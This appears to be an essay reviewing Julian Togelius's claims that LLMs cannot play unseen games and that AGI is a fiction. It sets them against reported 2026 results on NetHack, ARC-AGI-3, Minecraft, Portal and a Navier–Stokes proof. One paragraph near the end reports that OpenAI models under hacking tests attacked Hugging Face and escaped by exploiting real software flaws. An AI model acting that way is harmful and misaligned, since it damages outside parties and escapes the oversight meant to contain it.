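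A model that is good at coding can also play games by writing code. Lehrach and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 in which an LLM reads a game's rules and some recorded play, then writes a simulator that an ordinary tree search uses to plan. On a set of new board games, this worked better than asking the LLM for moves directly. The method weakens the claim that planning needs a ready-made simulator, at least for games simple enough to reproduce in code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four but also found a flaw in how developers check such simulators. A simulator can accurately predict the results of randomly chosen moves and still lead to poor play, for instance if it gets a rarely used but decisive rule wrong.

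*AutoHarness* (2026) applies the same idea to the scaffold by having the model write its own. If this works on games the model hasn't seen, the scaffold no longer depends on engineers who know the game, and Togelius's complaint about game-specific software is much weaker. GVGAI-LLM could not have shown this because it did not let the models run code.

### The top-100 test

Togelius and his co-authors propose testing whether a system can play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam, the PC game shop, or on Apple's App Store. The system must not have trained on the games, and it gets about as much playing time as a person would need. They call this "a very hard challenge that we are nowhere near solving".

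The test improves on the GVGAI contest in one respect, because commercial developers make the games and researchers don't choose which features appear. But the rule against earlier training is hard to enforce. Popular games have guides, wikis and hours of video online, and the data used to train a model on the web probably includes some of this material. The testers would also have to define winning for games that never end.

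The test also departs from the random sampling that Togelius and his co-authors proposed in 2011. Human players' purchases determine which games are included, and the position paper describes well-designed games as "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". A system that passed would show a human kind of generality. This makes the test reasonable for AGI as most people use the term, but Togelius argues in his book that human intelligence looks general only to humans.

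Failing the test would show that a system lacks one kind of breadth, but not how much useful or dangerous work it could do. NYU infers that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictable real world. But professional programming is part of the real world, and according to the paper, AI has effectively mastered coding.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had just run something close to a small version of the test. For *AI Gamestore*, they generated 100 games based on the top charts of Steam and the App Store and gave them to people and to seven leading vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take images. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They did worst where a player had to work out how the game's world behaves, remember things or plan. This is the strongest independent support for Togelius's view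 from that period, and because the games were newly made, the models could not have read walkthroughs of them. The models started badly, but the episodes were short, and a test of learning would have to follow the models for hours.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is some evidence against this argument. It plays 3D games and uses the company's Gemini model to reason about what it sees. According to Popular Science, the company calls it a significant step forward and says it can play games it did not train on. Togelius and his colleagues think such systems still need much improvement, and acting sensibly in a new game is a much smaller achievement than winning it as quickly as a human would. But they also wrote that researchers were "not even seriously attempting" general game playing, and SIMA 2 looks like a serious attempt.

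### Should a text model be able to play?

Many readers of the interview thought the puzzle had an easy solution. In *Why are large language models so terrible at video games?*, sxx0 (2026) opened a discussion of the interview on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. Several commenters replied that code is text and games are not, so nobody should expect a language model to play games.

The test results don't fit this explanation well. The models tested on GVGAI received the game as text and answered in text, and most still lost. The generated games in *Measuring General Intelligence* came with written descriptions. One commenter noted that LLMs also do badly at text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a room and types a command. Ying and colleagues tested models that can process images, and those also did badly.

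A better version of the objection is that a grid of characters is text in name only. People see it as a picture, while an LLM reads it as one long line, which also makes Sokoban levels hard for it to write. This would explain the spatial errors in GVGAI-LLM. If it is right, adding coordinates should have helped. Li and colleagues found that they made no significant difference, but report that check only for GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest models they tested.

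Togelius's main point holds even if the format explains every loss. He argues that these systems are not close to general intelligence, and a system that fails whenever a task doesn't suit its input format isn't general. He doesn't single out language models for this criticism, saying in the interview that "we do not have general game AI."

The objection bears on how long the weakness will last, since developers can change a format much more easily than invent a new way of learning. In the same discussion, a programmer who had connected LLMs to the puzzle game Baba Is You and given them path-finding tools reported that they were surprisingly good at it and that Gemini had solved every level tried. These were early, easy levels whose solutions are online. Eleven months earlier, a similar project had found that Claude Opus 4 struggled with the first level.

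## Through 2026: stronger agents, newer game results and his view of AGI claims

In *Saving peer review from AI slop requires getting rid of anonymous submissions* (Togelius, 2026), posted on 1 March, Togelius wrote that, given the right prompts, a model can write whole papers that experts in many disciplines would take for genuine research. He declined to say how many of these papers are correct or original, because that depends on the field, the model and the prompt. He was willing to allow AI in research, but he wanted authors to sign their submissions and a human to have written the whole text at some stage and checked the final version.

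By November he credited agents with much more. In *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026), he wrote that two years earlier AI agents had been "mediocre at coding and terrible at maths", and that they were now "in some senses, superhuman at both". His book, published two years earlier, had listed mathematics among the things LLMs do badly. An agent can now turn a research idea into a finished paper. In his own field, AI for games, he finds the typical agent-written paper fairly solid and quite boring. It makes a small advance on a minor problem, with good statistics and terrible writing. It wouldn't win an award, but it would once have been a respectable first paper for a PhD student. He expects agents to be much better at running complex research next year, but he is less sure that their writing will improve.

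Togelius thinks people must keep understanding and taste, by which he means the choice of questions. He expects technical PhD programmes to become more like art schools, which often take craft for granted and focus on helping students develop an artistic identity. He says senior professors already work this way because their students do most of the craft.

Togelius calls the danger "understanding debt", after technical debt, the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. It builds up when agents do so much of a researcher's work that the researcher no longer knows what is going on. A student who has an agent try forty variants of an algorithm, for example, may learn which one scored best without learning why, and then has no good basis for choosing the forty-first. Togelius admits that he has half-finished projects he will probably never publish, because he isn't ready to do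 the work of understanding them.

Understanding debt is a problem for the person giving the instructions, and better agents would probably make it worse, so it isn't evidence of a weakness in the models. Togelius's remarks about dull papers and bad prose do concern the models, but they are based only on his own reading in one field.

### NetHack, with the source code open

His spring claims about games were easier to test, and results from new models soon provided tests. On 21 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a decades-old dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. Death is permanent, and each new attempt starts in a different, randomly generated dungeon.

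In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) writes that, as far as he can determine, Astra's NetHack win is the first recorded by an LLM agent. It came on the third attempt and took 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a model would need a meticulously handcrafted scaffold. Astra built its own, with helper programs for the tedious parts and files for its memory, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

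That weakens two of Togelius's claims. The position paper treated the scaffold as a sign of dependence, because people who knew the game had to build it. Here the model built it, as *AutoHarness* had proposed. The win also counts against the conclusion that current LLMs have no way to build up knowledge over many hours of play, because the model kept its knowledge in files on a disk, which may be a crude kind of memory but was enough to win one of the hardest games there is.

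The claim about unseen games still stands, because NetHack was not unseen. Astra had access to the source code, and players have been writing advice about the game for decades. This wasn't exactly cheating, since *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the source as "practically a rite of passage" for human enthusiasts. Kenny thinks models could already explain NetHack perfectly well but failed to apply what they knew. So Astra overcame a real difficulty in applying knowledge, but it did not have to work out the rules of an unknown game.

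Ryan and colleagues also think the wins by AI and by earlier hand-written bots relied on lucky dungeons and "beginner-friendly" characters (Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie). They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and report that its product can find a winning path through nearly 80% of dungeons within five minutes. But the product searches through possible continuations, much as OLETS did with GVGAI's forward model, and that is a different problem from playing once with one life. Their complaint about luck is still fair, since one win in three attempts doesn't establish how often Astra would win.

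### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence on unfamiliar games. It is a set of small turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The LLMs in the GVGAI test, by contrast, were given the rules. The ARC Prize organisation, which makes the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

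ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score is 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one called the provider adapter. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The table gives the scores at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

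| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard scaffold at the highest. This supports Togelius's point that performance drops sharply when the surrounding software is poor, but it undercuts the lesson he drew from that, because the adapter contains no knowledge of any particular game. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score and calls the benchmark saturated. Someone who thinks a general system should manage with its own notes would give the lower score.

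The result hurts his argument most on learning speed. The position paper had contrasted a person, who needs a few hours, with a program that needs four million actions. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The comparison leaves out the thinking between actions, which was expensive. The runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while a human participant cost roughly $13 per game attempted.

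"Almost certain failure" at unseen games is therefore no longer a safe prediction for small puzzle games. These games are very different from most games on Steam, however, because they are deterministic, their goals are fixed and nothing happens until the player moves. Some of them are also public, so developers can train models for the format, though not on the hidden games used for these scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same abilities that *AI Gamestore* found weakest in models, so the scores are a reason to expect that those weaknesses have shrunk, but they don't show by how much on games that resemble commercial ones.

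### Long games and running clocks

Astra has also finished Portal, a commercial 3D puzzle game in which the player opens linked doorways between distant surfaces. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze set up the run. Notebookcheck reports that the model had no walkthrough or scripted help, but the game paused whenever it was reasoning. The run took 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Togelius's top-100 test limits playing time, which is hard to measure when the game pauses while the model reasons.

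Without the pause, speed can decide the outcome. Astbury (2026), in *From 8086 to AI*, rebuilt a 1989 shooting game for the web browser and tested AI players on it. One ship spent several minutes stuck at a rock. An AI player beat a boss, but Astbury also learned "a fairly decisive lesson about network latency", the delay while a distant computer answers. A slow connection would make an AI player lose, even though the delay has little to do with intelligence and engineers can shorten it.

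One way around the delay is to have the model write programs that play the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes how four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 did this in Minecraft, a game of gathering, building and fighting in a randomly generated world. Their only instruction was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. Nobody assigned them roles or wrote game logic. They controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots, so they didn't have to interpret a screen or press keys. They wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

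They reached the dragon's realm in half that time, and then needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. Along the way they died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes for each character. In Minecraft on the Easy setting, characters come back after dying, whereas in NetHack the first death would have ended the attempt. Even so, the team kept a plan going for more than a day, which Togelius's spring argument gave little reason to expect. Astra had failed at Minecraft only weeks before. In a 141-hour test it got further than any earlier AI, and after a monster blew it up it spent several hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

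The top-100 test requires an agent to play a full-sized commercial game with no prior knowledge of it. Astra has managed without prior knowledge, but on small puzzles. The wins at Portal and Minecraft were in full-sized games, but the web holds endless advice about both. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction, calling success within one game and the transfer of that ability to another "separate achievements". In August, *From Atari to EVE Online*, Google DeepMind's account of its games research (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), still treated a truly general gaming agent as hypothetical, something that "would" be useful to developers. Togelius can reasonably say that nobody has passed his test, but the claim that researchers are "nowhere near" passing it is much harder to defend than it was in February.

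### Making games and proving theorems

NYU had framed the interview around a paradox, that LLMs can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. LLMs have also become better at writing games. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) says earlier models could make things that looked like games but weren't much fun. In October he made four that he enjoyed, without looking at the code, and he credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in particular. One of them, a spot-the-difference game with computer-generated trees, needed only one prompt. For another, he told the model to make it "a LOT more fun", and it did. He doubts that Astra's sense of fun is as good.

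This fits poorly with Togelius's explanation that coding came first because it has clear goals and quick feedback, since no automatic test can tell whether a game is fun. In 2023, his own group's models needed large sets of existing Sokoban levels to make good new ones. But Willison is one player judging games made to his own taste, and he says he hasn't done an exhaustive study. He also supplied the ideas and asked for the changes. He thinks the remaining challenge is coming up with new and delightful concepts, which is close to what Togelius says about taste in research.

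Mathematics seems to fit the comparison with coding better, although Togelius doesn't make this comparison in his November post. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), an internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

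In one way, a proof checker gives more reliable feedback than software tests, because wrong code can pass its tests but a false step doesn't get through Lean. For a long proof, though, it gives little feedback on the overall approach. It can reject line 400 without showing that the approach was hopeless from line 10, much as the death in the swamp didn't show where the player had gone wrong. The training data also couldn't have contained a proof that nobody had found. So quick, reliable checking helps to explain why models succeeded early in mathematics, but the novelty of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that they can cope with more of what makes games hard than Togelius's account implied.

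### A "convenient fiction"

None of this has changed Togelius's scepticism about AGI. NYU's *AGI's ETA*, a short notice of a feature about AGI hype, reports that he calls the concept a convenient fiction. He worries more that people will hand over so much of their thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

In September, two executives with a commercial interest in AI said that AGI was here. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Togelius had made much the same complaint in his book.

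His most direct answer to the companies came on 4 November in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with five co-authors. The paper calls the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". It names OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for labs to "pace the frontier". Its main target is a paper by Alan Chan, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that AI will then improve very fast. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that the ability to write and debug code is "hardly sufficient". Progress needs better hardware, data, model designs and training environments, and could stall at any of them. It might even depend on discoveries in cognitive science not yet made. They conclude that any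 rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim".

The bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a forecast as definite as 2028, but they don't justify a probability near zero. If nobody knows what AGI requires, nobody can know that the missing piece is far away. The paper also asks why, if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, anyone should think that their machines will know. But one of OpenAI's models produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which people hadn't known how to solve.

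Six days later Togelius wrote that agents could carry out research in his own branch of AI and would be much better at it in a year. That is part of what Chan and colleagues predict. The two positions are compatible if the dull papers never add up to a conceptual advance, which is probably his view, given how much he emphasizes taste. But that is an uncertain prediction about where progress comes from, so "baseless" is a strong word for people who disagree.

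Hattiangadi and colleagues also discuss an incident in July, when OpenAI models being tested on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They reject talk of models "going rogue" because they think the models have no intentions. They hold OpenAI fully responsible, since it had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. Their argument about blame is persuasive, but the models got out by exploiting real flaws in real software, whereas Togelius had taken comfort in his 2024 book from the idea that somebody would have to give a dangerous system its access. A more capable model could do more damage in the same way, whether or not it had intentions.

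He can accept that AI has superhuman skills and still reject claims of AGI without contradicting himself. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess, and he has never thought that any number of such skills adds up to a single quantity called general intelligence, even in people. This makes "AGI is not near" an odd claim for him to sign, because it treats AGI as a coherent thing that could arrive. He is probably using the term as the companies do and denying that they have shown what they say. His book's working definition is harder to reconcile with his position, because it required only systems much more general than the AI of the day. Compared with the AI of September 2024, agents that went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics and learned to solve puzzle games without instructions have a decent claim to meet that definition.

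Togelius therefore faces the charge that he moves the goalposts. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, reports a version of this charge from a commentary in Nature, though he doesn't accept it. The commentary argues that critics should judge machines as they judge people, by breadth and depth across many domains rather than by perfection, and that LLMs already meet this standard. The top-100 test looks vulnerable to this argument, since many generally intelligent people would fail at some of its games.

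Togelius has a better defence than most sceptics against the charge of moving goalposts, because he published his test in February, months before Astra's results, and he and Schaul had described the habit back in 2011. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, and Miles Brundage also committed themselves early. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to that list when he answered Huang. ARC Prize had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra an AGI is consistent with its earlier position. Togelius's commitment is looser than Marcus's in one respect, because he regards AGI as a fiction and could still conclude only that a system that won all hundred games was very good at games.
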